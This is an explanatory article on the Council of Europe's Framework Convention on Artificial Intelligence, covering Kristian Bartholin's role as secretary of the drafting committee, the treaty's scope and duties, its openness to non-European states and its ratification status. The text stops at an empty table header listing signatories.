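# Kristian Bartholin on the Council of Europe's AI convention as a global treaty

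## Kristian Bartholin and the making of the AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty under which states commit to keeping the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states in Strasbourg, completed it in 2024 after about five years of work and describes it as "the first international legally binding instrument in this field". Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's Secretary General, went a little further when the Council of Europe announced the treaty's adoption, calling it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty".

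That description combines claims about whether the treaty was first, whether it is legally binding, and how widely it applies. Each should be checked separately, because a treaty can be the first of its kind and open to states on every continent without binding any of them when they sign it.

Kristian Bartholin, a Danish lawyer, was secretary of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), the body of government delegations that drafted and negotiated the Convention. According to the speaker page *Kristian Bartholin*, from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), he earned a law degree at the University of Copenhagen in 1996, then worked for the Danish government and, on secondment, for the European Commission. He joined the Council of Europe in 2007 and held posts in its criminal law and counter-terrorism divisions, where he was co-secretary of the intergovernmental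 committees on those subjects. He became secretary of the CAI in 2022 and also headed the Council of Europe's Digital Development Unit.

Bartholin has since left both posts. The Council of Europe (2025) lists Albina Ovcearenco as the holder of both in its programme for a university event in Madrid on 5 September 2025.

### The Council of Europe, the EU and the terms of a treaty

Western European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949. Its members now include all 27 European Union states and 19 others, among them the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. According to the Council of Europe, all its members have signed up to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights oversees how they carry it out.

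The European Union is separate from the Council of Europe and can pass laws. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in its member states. The Council of Europe has no such power over AI. Its member governments can draft a treaty, and each state then decides whether to join. People confuse the two bodies often enough that Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the CAI during the negotiations, explained the difference at an Internet Governance Forum session in December 2024. Digital Watch summarised the session in *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

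The difference mattered in the negotiations too, since the European Commission took part on behalf of the EU's 27 states. Two heads of delegation disagreed about it in public on 19 June 2024 at EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet governance. According to the machine-made transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer who led Spain's delegation, said there would have been no Convention without the AI Act, because EU states already had detailed rules for private companies and so could accept a treaty of very general principles. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, answered no to the same question. He had often argued in the negotiations, sometimes to the Commission's displeasure, that European law is of no interest to Canada when it signs an international treaty. Both may be right about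 their own side, since an EU state already has stricter law at home, whereas a state with no AI legislation would start from the Convention.

Signature is a state's formal sign of support for a treaty and does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. Ratification is the later act by which a signatory consents to be bound. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it. These distinctions are not always clear in official language. For example, the Council of Europe writes on its page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* that with the signatures in Vilnius the Convention "has become" the first legally binding treaty in its field.

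A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and lets each party choose how to meet them. Speaking to the EuroDIG audience, Fairchild compared this to requiring every country to have a cat that catches mice, whatever the cat's colour or the length of its tail.

### Five years of drafting

The work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a binding instrument was feasible. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a speech from November 2024, Hanne Juncher, a director at the Council of Europe, explained that the feasibility study concluded that international law needed to regulate AI, and that a second analysis outlined what a treaty might contain (Juncher, 2024).

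The idea of reaching beyond Europe was already circulating by then, so it did not start with Bartholin as secretary of the CAI, whatever he later contributed to it. While the CAHAI was still at work, the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from the national parliaments, called for a binding instrument, possibly a convention also open to non-member states. PACE recalled that request in its 2024 opinion welcoming the finished draft.

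The CAI took over in 2022. Its instructions came from the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, in which the members' foreign ministers or their deputies sit. In the terms of reference, the ministers asked the CAI to "establish an international negotiation process" and work out a legal framework for AI. The framework "can be composed of" a binding instrument with common principles and further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors. This passage allowed for a treaty but did not quite demand one. According to Juncher, however, the ministers told the CAI to produce a legally binding treaty with global reach. Juncher may have had in mind separate decisions of the ministers, which the terms also mention.

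Political pressure to finish came from the member countries' heads of state and government, who promised at their 2023 Reykjavík summit to finalise the Convention as a priority. More delegations joined as the talks went on, and by the end the 46 members, the EU and 11 non-member states had taken part, along with 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry. Hernández Ramos told the EuroDIG audience that he had not expected the negotiators to succeed, because the time was so short and the subject so hard. Several governments wanted detailed national laws first and an international text afterwards, and the only way to keep their support, he said, was to settle for very general principles. Spain and others had wanted more, including a specific list of rights concerning AI. Fairchild defended the compromise, arguing that a limited agreement was better than none.

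The CAI held its tenth plenary meeting in Strasbourg from 11 to 14 March 2024. According to Agence Europe, the Secretary General announced on 15 March that the text was final. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024.

### What a committee secretary decides

The secretary of a Council of Europe committee like the CAI is a member of its staff, not its leader. Under *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), the Secretary General provides each committee with its staff, including the secretary. Each member state has one vote. The members elect a chair from among themselves, who conducts the proceedings and sums up the conclusions.

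Voting was not the normal way to settle a treaty text. Agence Europe described the CAI as an ad hoc committee. Under the resolution, only the permanent steering committees decide matters of substance by vote, with a two-thirds majority. Other committees vote only on procedure. On substance, they make unanimous recommendations or, if they can't agree, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. The final decision then lay with the Committee of Ministers, where the CAI's secretary also had no vote.

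The Secretariat, the officials who prepare a committee's texts and run its meetings, still has a considerable role. The Secretary General, in practice through officials such as Bartholin, prepares and distributes the documents that a committee discusses, drafts the reports of its meetings and drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair. A document that requires a decision may come from the Secretariat or from a government, and members should receive it at least three weeks in advance. The Secretary General's representative may speak at any time on any subject under discussion. Someone who writes the first draft of a compromise, and then the report of how delegations received it, can influence a treaty considerably without any power to decide its text. How far Bartholin did so is hard to judge from outside, because committees meet in private and the Secretariat drafts their published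 reports.

The team was small. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the March 2024 plenary, to which 43 of the 46 member states sent representatives, lists five people under the CAI Secretariat: Bartholin as secretary, Louise Riondel as co-secretary, Vadim Pak as administrator and two assistants. At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos thanked the Secretariat for doing "a very good job" and named three people, whom the transcription software recorded as "Christian, Badim and Luis". These are almost certainly Bartholin, Pak and Riondel. Fairchild also thanked "Christian", apparently after spotting him in the audience. Such thanks are customary at the end of a negotiation, so although they confirm that Bartholin was at the centre of the work, they reveal little about what he argued for.

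### Bartholin's statements and the Secretariat's position

There appears to be no published text of any public remarks by Bartholin on the treaty being the first of its kind and legally binding, on its openness to non-members or on its prospects for ratification. The speaker page *Kristian Bartholin*, from the Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference in Venice, describes him as head of the Digital Development Unit and secretary of the CAI, and lists two sessions he took part in. On 13 June 2024, four weeks after the treaty's adoption, he was on a panel about the AI norms that the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD were each preparing. This is where he is most likely to have discussed the treaty's global role.

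The second session, on 15 May 2025, was about generative AI in law enforcement and national security, according to the announcement *Privacy Symposium Conference* (2025). The announcement lists the law professor Theodore Christakis as chair and Bartholin as the panelist for the Council of Europe, alongside speakers from Europol, Interpol and OpenAI.

On other public occasions, Bartholin's colleagues spoke. He is not among the speakers in the transcript of the EuroDIG session, nor on the speaker list for the Internet Governance Forum session that December. When the think tank Friends of Europe recorded its podcast *AI & Democracy* on the Convention, Juncher spoke for the Council of Europe. This is unsurprising, because a committee secretary works for all the delegations and has good reason to leave advocacy to the chair and senior officials. But it means that the phrase "first legally binding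 international treaty on AI", which often appears near Bartholin's name, is the organisation's and cannot be shown to be his.

The closest thing to evidence of Bartholin's own view is a remark by Schneider at EuroDIG. Schneider recalled a long dispute over whether to write a European convention, based on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court's case law, or a text that would also attract countries outside Europe. There were "hard fights", he said, and critics attacked him in the media for being too inviting to non-Europeans. "I was convinced, and so was the Secretariat," he said, that it was important to try for global reach, because companies develop most AI systems outside the EU or outside Europe.

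Schneider worked with the Secretariat throughout the negotiations and was in a position to know its views. But he was also defending a choice that had drawn criticism, so as chair he may have wanted to show that others supported it, and he named no individual. It seems safe to conclude that the office in which Bartholin served as secretary favoured a treaty with global reach. It is unclear from the remark whether Bartholin pressed for this himself or mainly carried out what the ministers had asked for.

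Juncher's speech of November 2024 is the fullest statement of the same position by a serving official. Juncher called the Convention "the world's first" treaty on AI and hoped it would become the global standard for AI systems that affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Juncher argued that no country or region can deal with AI alone, and that companies working across borders need a level playing field. The speech closed by encouraging like-minded states, members and non-members alike, "to accede". Strictly speaking, no state could accede yet. Accession is for states that could not sign, and it requires an invitation and is possible only after the Convention enters into force.

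Eunews reported that, at the signing in Vilnius, Pejčinović Burić hoped ratifications would follow quickly. A year later, at the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, the Deputy Secretary General was still urging member states and countries outside Europe to sign and ratify the Convention, which he called "the first ever binding international treaty on Artificial Intelligence".

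## What "first legally binding international treaty on AI" means

International texts on AI and binding rules on AI existed before the Convention, but no treaty was devoted to the subject. The Convention can accurately be called the first because it is a treaty, but the phrase "legally binding" needs more explanation.

### The Convention and earlier instruments

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Both reach many more countries than the Convention. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU have adopted the OECD's principles, and that UNESCO's recommendation applies to all 194 of its members. But Hoxtell, a researcher at the Global Public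 Policy Institute, classes such texts as soft law. They carry some moral and political weight, but a government that ignores them breaks no legal obligation.

The EU's AI Act is a harder comparison because it is binding, applies in 27 countries, and entered into force in August 2024, a month before the Convention opened for signature. However, it is the law of one bloc and not a treaty, so no member state had to ratify it. In its June 2025 proposal that the EU conclude the Convention, the European Commission calls the AI Act "the first comprehensive regulation" on AI, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). That description is compatible with the Convention being the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

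Some older treaties also apply to AI without being about it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects privacy whether or not a state uses AI to violate it. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention comes closer to being about AI. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that its modernised version includes a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having one's views considered. Compared with these treaties, the AI convention can still be called the first devoted to AI, but it did not set the first binding rules on AI to apply in more than one country.

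The treaty is a framework convention, a form the Council of Europe seldom uses. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, traces this choice to the feasibility study of 2020. According to the study, an ordinary convention would impose more concrete obligations and could give rights directly to people or companies. The study's arguments for the looser form were that detailed rules might be premature, that rigid ones could obstruct innovation and that states would be more willing to join.

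### Whom the Convention binds, and when

"Legally binding" describes the type of instrument, not whether the Convention already binds anyone. In late October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The Convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, so it was not yet in force even for the EU. Under general treaty law, a signatory that is deciding whether to ratify has only a limited duty not to act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

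Once in force, the Convention will bind states and the EU, but not companies. Stoyanova contrasts this with the AI Act, which regulates the providers and users of AI systems directly.

A party can't choose which articles to accept. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted permits only one reservation (a formal statement by which a state limits its obligations). It is for federal states, whose central governments may lack power over matters that belong to their regions. Even with this reservation, the Convention applies in full to the central government. Any party may withdraw from the Convention, with effect a little over three months after it gives notice.

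### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3 defines the Convention's scope, starting with the public sector. Each party must apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities, and of private actors working on their behalf, wherever those activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty defines "public authority" as any public-law body at any level, including municipalities, and any private person who exercises official powers. A company that runs a public service under a government contract therefore falls under the same rules as the government.

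The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but there are few other sources to rely on. When Stoyanova asked the CAI Secretariat for the negotiating papers, it replied in April 2025 that they were not open to the public.

For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the Convention's substance, to private companies as well, or take "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. The negotiators accepted this arrangement largely to keep the support of the United States and several other governments.

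According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" need not include new legislation. On paper, each party must do something, but administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough. The drafters expected parties that took this route to develop their approach over time.

The article then sets three limits:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work stays within the Convention's scope unless national security is at stake.
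- **Research and development.** The Convention does not apply to work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes the system available, the drafters expected it in principle to comply, including in how the developer designed it.
- **National defence.** This is outside the Convention entirely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

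A party may choose to apply the Convention to national security work, such as that of its intelligence services, but national defence is out of scope regardless.

The Treaty Database contains only three declarations on private actors, and they show how widely parties' approaches could differ. When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared without qualification that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. When the EU ratified in May 2026, it chose to apply the chapters "through the implementation of" the AI Act, with other EU law contributing where relevant. In practice, companies in the EU will therefore meet most of the Convention's requirements by complying with existing EU law.

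Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ much in law, because a state that applies the chapters to companies can still choose how to do so, and a state that takes other measures must still address the same risks. This may be a correct reading of the text, but politically, Norway has given its courts and citizens a much clearer standard to hold it to than Ukraine has.

### Duties and supervision

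Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some end. The word "maintain" means that a state whose existing laws already achieve that end need not pass new ones. The Convention obliges parties to make existing human rights effective where AI is involved. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, it does not aim to create new ones.

The principles in Chapter III cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The provision on innovation is the weakest, since it only calls on parties to enable supervised testing environments "as appropriate".

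Chapter IV covers remedies. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, parties must have measures to ensure that relevant information is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest a decision the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also "seek to ensure", as the context allows, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

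Chapter V requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems throughout their life, with testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but the Convention itself does not ban any.

Article 26 of the convention requires every party to have at least one independent and impartial domestic mechanism for overseeing compliance, with adequate powers and resources. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private actors. The Conference, made up of the parties' representatives, can discuss problems and make recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expected parties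 to take them into account in good faith. The Conference will write its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, so nobody yet knows how closely it will examine the reports.

The Convention has no dedicated court. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the Convention must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, which may include the Conference. The Convention also doesn't give individuals an international body to complain to. Someone in a Council of Europe member state can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only by arguing that the state violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

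### One hiring system in two states

Suppose a city government and a private retailer use the same software to rank job applicants, and the software systematically marks down older women. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

Once the Convention is in force, a state that has ratified it must apply it to the city's hiring, because the city is a public authority. The state must have measures to counter discrimination by the software and to assess its risks. If the software significantly affects the applicant's rights, she should be able to get enough information to contest her rejection, and to complain to an authority. The same applies if the city pays a recruitment firm to run the software.

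The retailer's duties depend on the state's declaration. If the state made Norway's choice, it must apply the same principles and obligations to the retailer, so the rejected applicant should have comparable protection. If it made Ukraine's choice, it must still address the risk, but it might do so through guidance to employers or an industry code. Either way, the applicant would rely on national law, because the Convention does not bind the retailer directly.

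If the state has signed the Convention but not ratified it, she can't rely on it against either employer. Both may well be breaking national discrimination law, and the city may be violating human rights treaties that the state ratified long ago. But the Convention doesn't require the state to make the software's role visible to her, and she may never find out that a machine ranked her.

### How much does it bind?

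Some of the sharpest criticism came from supporters of the treaty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, had representatives in the Commission's delegation. In a statement of 11 March 2024, the day the CAI's last plenary opened, the EDPS (2024) said it had supported a first binding instrument from the beginning. But it called the draft a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. It also objected that limiting the treaty to public bodies would defeat its stated aim of cutting across sectors. The final text avoids that outright limit, but the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) still regretted that the finished draft did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

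Hoxtell recounts that civil society groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations that without enforceable rights, the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. They also feared that governments would use the national security exemption to cover up abuses. Hoxtell largely shares the concern and expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness. But Hoxtell overstates the point by writing that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. Article 3 obliges every party to address the risks from private actors, though it doesn't specify how.

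The critics' best evidence is the drafting history. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the early versions applied directly to private actors and gave people specific rights, such as the right to access records, to get human review and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. The first draft also set levels of risk, with bans for the highest. None of this is in the final text in that form. Stoyanova also criticizes the word "significantly" in the provisions on remedies and safeguards, because human rights law normally requires a remedy for minor interferences too. Under the Convention, each party decides what counts as significant.

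Yet Stoyanova argues that abstract rules can be as demanding as detailed ones. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can escape the "high-risk" category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The Convention does not begin by sorting systems, so its general duties apply to every system within its scope. Its principles could also help courts decide what existing human rights require of AI. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties, and it had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system when Stoyanova wrote. It might, for instance, draw on the principles of dignity and autonomy to recognise a right to refuse an automated decision in some situations. This is plausible, but it depends on judges choosing to do it, and the Court has no jurisdiction over signatories such as Canada or Japan.

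Fairchild defended general rules more simply, with a comparison to a cat that must catch mice. Fairchild also told the EuroDIG audience that treaties usually strengthen existing national laws, but most countries had no AI law to start from. For those countries, even a modest common minimum would be a real change.

It is hard to say when a state's measures fall short of the Convention's requirements. The explanatory report describes the duty to protect human rights as an obligation of result, which Stoyanova finds confusing. Almost any activity causes some harm, and courts do not treat every instance as a violation. They ask whether the state knew of the risk and could reasonably have done more. The Convention gives little guidance on how much protection is enough, and each government reports on its own measures.

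The claim that little in the Convention is binding still seems too strong for public authorities. Outside security and defence, a party must apply the whole Convention to them and cannot opt out by declaration. The critics are closer to the truth about private companies. A government could respond with a voluntary code and report that it had addressed the risks, and no court would have the power under the Convention to overrule it.

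## How open the treaty is to states outside Europe

The Convention's rules on private companies are loose largely because the negotiators wanted states outside Europe to join. The non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty may sign it. Other non-members can join only later and by invitation.

Only 11 states outside the Council of Europe may sign the Convention, but officials sometimes describe this less precisely. In October 2023 Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, told a meeting in Kyoto that the Convention would be "open to signature from countries around the world", according to the transcript of the IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023).

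### The 11 non-members in the negotiations

Seven of the 11 are in the Americas: Argentina, Canada, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The other four are Australia, the Holy See, Israel and Japan. The Council of Europe lists only Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States as observer states, and the other six as non-members. Accounts of the treaty often mistakenly call all 11 observer states, which is understandable because none of them had a vote in the CAI.

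Observer status does not affect a state's right to sign, but the observer states generally had longer to influence the text. Canada, Japan and the United States had already taken part in the CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor. Berge told the Kyoto audience that Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined the negotiations that same week. By then the CAI had published a consolidated draft, and the talks had only five months left. Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation, said that Australia joined towards the end. He was speaking in a personal capacity at the session recorded in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

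Berge invited other "like-minded countries" to join, so the negotiations were open to more states than took part. But Hoxtell explains that any state not already a member or observer had to be formally admitted by consensus of the member states.

### Who may sign and who needs an invitation

Article 30 opens the Convention for signature to the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the non-members that "have participated in its elaboration". The EU signed on behalf of its 27 states, and Finke said that they would not sign or ratify separately. In practice, this leaves 31 possible signatories: the EU, the 19 other members and the 11 participating non-members. According to EU Monitor, the European Commission noted in its proposal for the EU to conclude the Convention that those entitled to sign may do so "at any time".

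Article 31 covers every other state. Once the Convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite such a state to accede, but it must first consult the parties and obtain their unanimous consent. The Committee must then approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and every party with a seat on the Committee must vote in favour.

Any single party can therefore keep a state out, including a non-European party or the EU, which has no seat on the Committee but must still consent as a party. A Council of Europe member that has not ratified has an ordinary vote but no veto. A non-member that has only signed, such as the United States, has neither. Accession also has to wait for entry into force, because until then there are no parties to consent.

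Hoxtell's description of the Convention as "universally open to accession" therefore overstates its openness. Schneider, the CAI's chair during the negotiations, was more careful at an Internet Governance Forum session on the treaty in December 2024. According to the forum's transcript, he said any country could become part of the process if it lived up to certain standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But Article 31 contains no such test, so the parties could admit a state with a poor record or turn down one with a good record for political reasons.

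### Costa Rica and Brazil

Costa Rica took part in the negotiations but had not signed by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's list of signatories. It can sign at any time without anyone's permission. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will deal with private companies. To ratify, it must complete its own approval procedure and deposit its ratification with the Secretary General. If it did so on 10 March 2028 and the Convention was already in force, the three-month waiting period would end on 10 June and the Convention would bind Costa Rica from 1 July. If the Convention was not yet in force, Costa Rica's ratification would count towards the number required for it to enter into force.

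Brazil did not take part, so it can't sign. Once the Convention is in force, a note by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office sets out what Brazil would have to do:

1. Brazil's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on instructions, writes to the Secretary General asking to accede. The Committee of Ministers could invite Brazil on its own initiative, but by custom the state asks first.
2. The Secretariat consults all 46 member states, including those that have not ratified, and any parties from outside the Council of Europe.
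3. A group of the Committee's diplomats that handles legal cooperation examines the request. The Committee then decides, with the unanimous agreement of the parties.
4. If the answer is yes, Brazil has five years to use the invitation. It deposits its accession in Strasbourg, and the same three-month waiting period applies.

Kenya would follow the same route. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in becoming observers in the Council of Europe's AI work. Observer status would let them take part in later discussions, but presumably would not give them the right to sign, because the drafting is over.

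Once they had joined, Costa Rica and Brazil would have the same rights and duties, including a financial contribution to the Convention's monitoring. Both would have to accept the existing text. At the December 2024 session, a representative of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked whether newcomers could adjust the treaty. Fairchild, Canada's head of delegation, said they could not, but that they could help to review it in the Conference of the Parties.

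Costa Rica and Brazil would still not have quite the same standing as a European party. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and neither state has a seat there. Either could still block an amendment, since it takes effect only when every party has accepted it. They could also face restrictions in the Conference if the Committee of Ministers broke off relations with them over human rights or the rule of law.

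### A European treaty or a global one

The negotiators could have written a treaty for Europe, based on the European Convention on Human Rights and the case law of its court. This would have had clear advantages for the 46 members, which already accept the court's judgments, because the court has well-developed tests for when a state may limit a right. To join, Canada or Japan would have had to accept a body of law they had no part in making.

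Article 4 reflects the looser approach that prevailed. It requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations, as set out in "applicable international law and in its domestic law". Norway's obligations include those under the European Convention on Human Rights, while Japan's come from other treaties and Japanese law, so the article would hold the two states to different standards.

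Schneider's main argument for global reach was that most AI systems come from outside the EU, or outside Europe. Fairchild told the EuroDIG audience in June 2024 that Canada's job as an observer was to keep the text applicable "to the greatest number of states", including those that might join later. Mauricio Gibson, a British official, said at the December 2024 session that an overly prescriptive treaty would be hard for many countries to join, such as those whose regulation of AI is still at an early stage.

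The critics answered that a treaty loose enough for every state to accept might protect very few people. At EuroDIG, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding convention adds if states may leave its implementation to companies' self-regulation. Hernández Ramos, speaking for Spain, replied that the AI Act already dealt with this in the EU. The problem was the countries outside the EU, he said, and having a general agreement and trusting them to regulate was better than having nothing.

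His reply is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the case for global reach. If the treaty has to extend beyond Europe because companies develop most AI elsewhere, then its rules for companies matter most in the countries where they do so. But the negotiators loosened those rules to attract those countries.

The treaty's global ambition explains only part of its vagueness. Finke agreed that a global approach meant accommodating more diverse interests, but also blamed the short schedule. The delegations had about a year and a half, and specific rules take longer to negotiate than abstract principles. A purely European treaty written that quickly might also have been vague.

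### How the private-sector compromise came about

Hoxtell gives the most detailed account of the bargaining, drawing on seven interviews from July and August 2025. The unnamed interviewees include a government negotiator, a European Commission official and two members of the CAI's bureau. Hoxtell concludes that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, setting much of the agenda and shaping the main provisions.

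The European Commission and the Biden administration were both constrained by politics at home. The Commission was still negotiating the AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. It deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to help in its rivalry with China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and the administration could not promise to regulate companies without the legal power to do so.

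The delegations argued over two models:

- **Opt-out.** The Convention would cover private companies by default, but a state could exempt itself from this part. The EU supported this model, which was closest to the AI Act.
- **Opt-in.** The Convention would cover only public authorities and companies working for them, unless a state chose to extend it to other companies. The United States said it could sign only on this basis, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed it.

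No state has to apply the Convention's detailed chapters to companies, and in that sense Hoxtell is right that the opt-in model prevailed. But the Commission secured a requirement that a pure opt-in model would have lacked. Each party must declare how it will address the risks from private actors. According to Hoxtell, this allowed the United States to sign without the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

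Companies had little reason to object, because it was clear early on that the treaty would place no new obligations on them directly. Hoxtell notes that Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those represented in the talks, and that private-sector attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the CAI released its working draft in July 2023. Civil society groups opposed the compromise to the end, arguing that most of the risks to human rights come from private companies' design and use of AI. But the governments had excluded them from the group that drafted the text.

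The United States is not solely to blame, because the Commission and many EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few countries would join. With the AI Act on its way, they could be flexible.

The roles were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, while the EU insisted on an exemption like the one in the AI Act. According to Hoxtell, the Americans argued that because any government might one day join, obligations on national security would keep out states that disrespect human rights, such as China, unless they accepted limits on their security services. So although the desire for a global treaty weakened the rules on companies, it was also an argument for stronger rules on intelligence agencies. The United States eventually gave way to the EU.

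The private-sector compromise won the American signature, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the treaty under the Trump administration. If so, the other parties will have a weaker treaty that doesn't bind the country that pressed hardest for the compromise. The compromise may still help bring in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which wanted the same flexibility.

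### Which countries are missing

The Convention's preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework", and the principles can apply globally because nothing in them is specific to Europe. But the Council of Europe's 46 members and the 11 non-members that took part in the negotiations make up fewer than a third of the world's states. No African state took part, and Japan and Israel were the only Asian participants from outside the Council of Europe. China, India and Russia were absent, and Hoxtell argues that this leaves the treaty with a legitimacy gap.

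China's absence is unsurprising because the treaty concerns democracy and American officials saw it partly as a way to compete with China. Those reasons don't explain the absence of India and Africa's democracies. Their absence is a bigger problem for the claim that the treaty is global, because the Convention is supposed to suit countries like them.

The Council of Europe has tried to interest more states outside Europe since the treaty talks ended. Hoxtell reports that Juncher discussed the treaty with the African Union in Cairo in November 2024. Schneider said in December 2024 that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were in contact with the Council of Europe about taking part.

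### The Budapest Convention as a precedent

Schneider and other supporters often point to the Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026. Two more states had signed it, and 13 had been invited to accede. Since the Council of Europe has 46 members, at least 36 of the parties are not members. The Council of Europe's *Milestones* lists Brazil, Tunisia, Benin, Rwanda, Fiji and Vanuatu among those that have joined the convention since 2022.

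The Budapest Convention also admits new states by invitation. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, a government writes to the Secretary General and is invited once the existing parties agree. So requiring an invitation does not by itself prevent a treaty from spreading widely.

There are better reasons to doubt that the AI convention will do as well as the Budapest Convention, which has had 25 years to grow and offers its parties cooperation with other countries in investigating crime and obtaining electronic evidence. Under the AI convention, governments mostly agree to restrain themselves and supervise others. Its most practical tool is HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the risks and impact of AI systems, and Hoxtell notes that states can use it without signing the treaty. Joining mainly gives a state a seat in the Conference of the Parties, which Hoxtell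 thinks could attract some governments if enough important states ratify first.

China is neither a party to the Budapest Convention nor an observer, and has instead backed Russian proposals for a rival treaty at the United Nations, according to EU Cyber Direct. The AI convention could probably match the Budapest Convention's reach without including China.

Brazil, Cameroon and Ecuador may be the first test of the treaty's openness to states outside Europe. All three have joined the Budapest Convention since 2022 and have shown interest in the Council of Europe's AI work, so they know the accession procedure and would need only a reason to join the AI convention.

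## From signature in Vilnius to entry into force

The Committee of Ministers cannot invite Brazil, or any other state that missed the negotiations, to join the Convention until it enters into force. By late November 2026 two signatories had ratified it, the EU in May and Bosnia and Herzegovina in October. The Convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states of the Council of Europe.

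### The 21 signatories

Nine states and the EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Agence Europe lists the states as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eunews reported that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, signed for the EU. Another 11 states had signed by June 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

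| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
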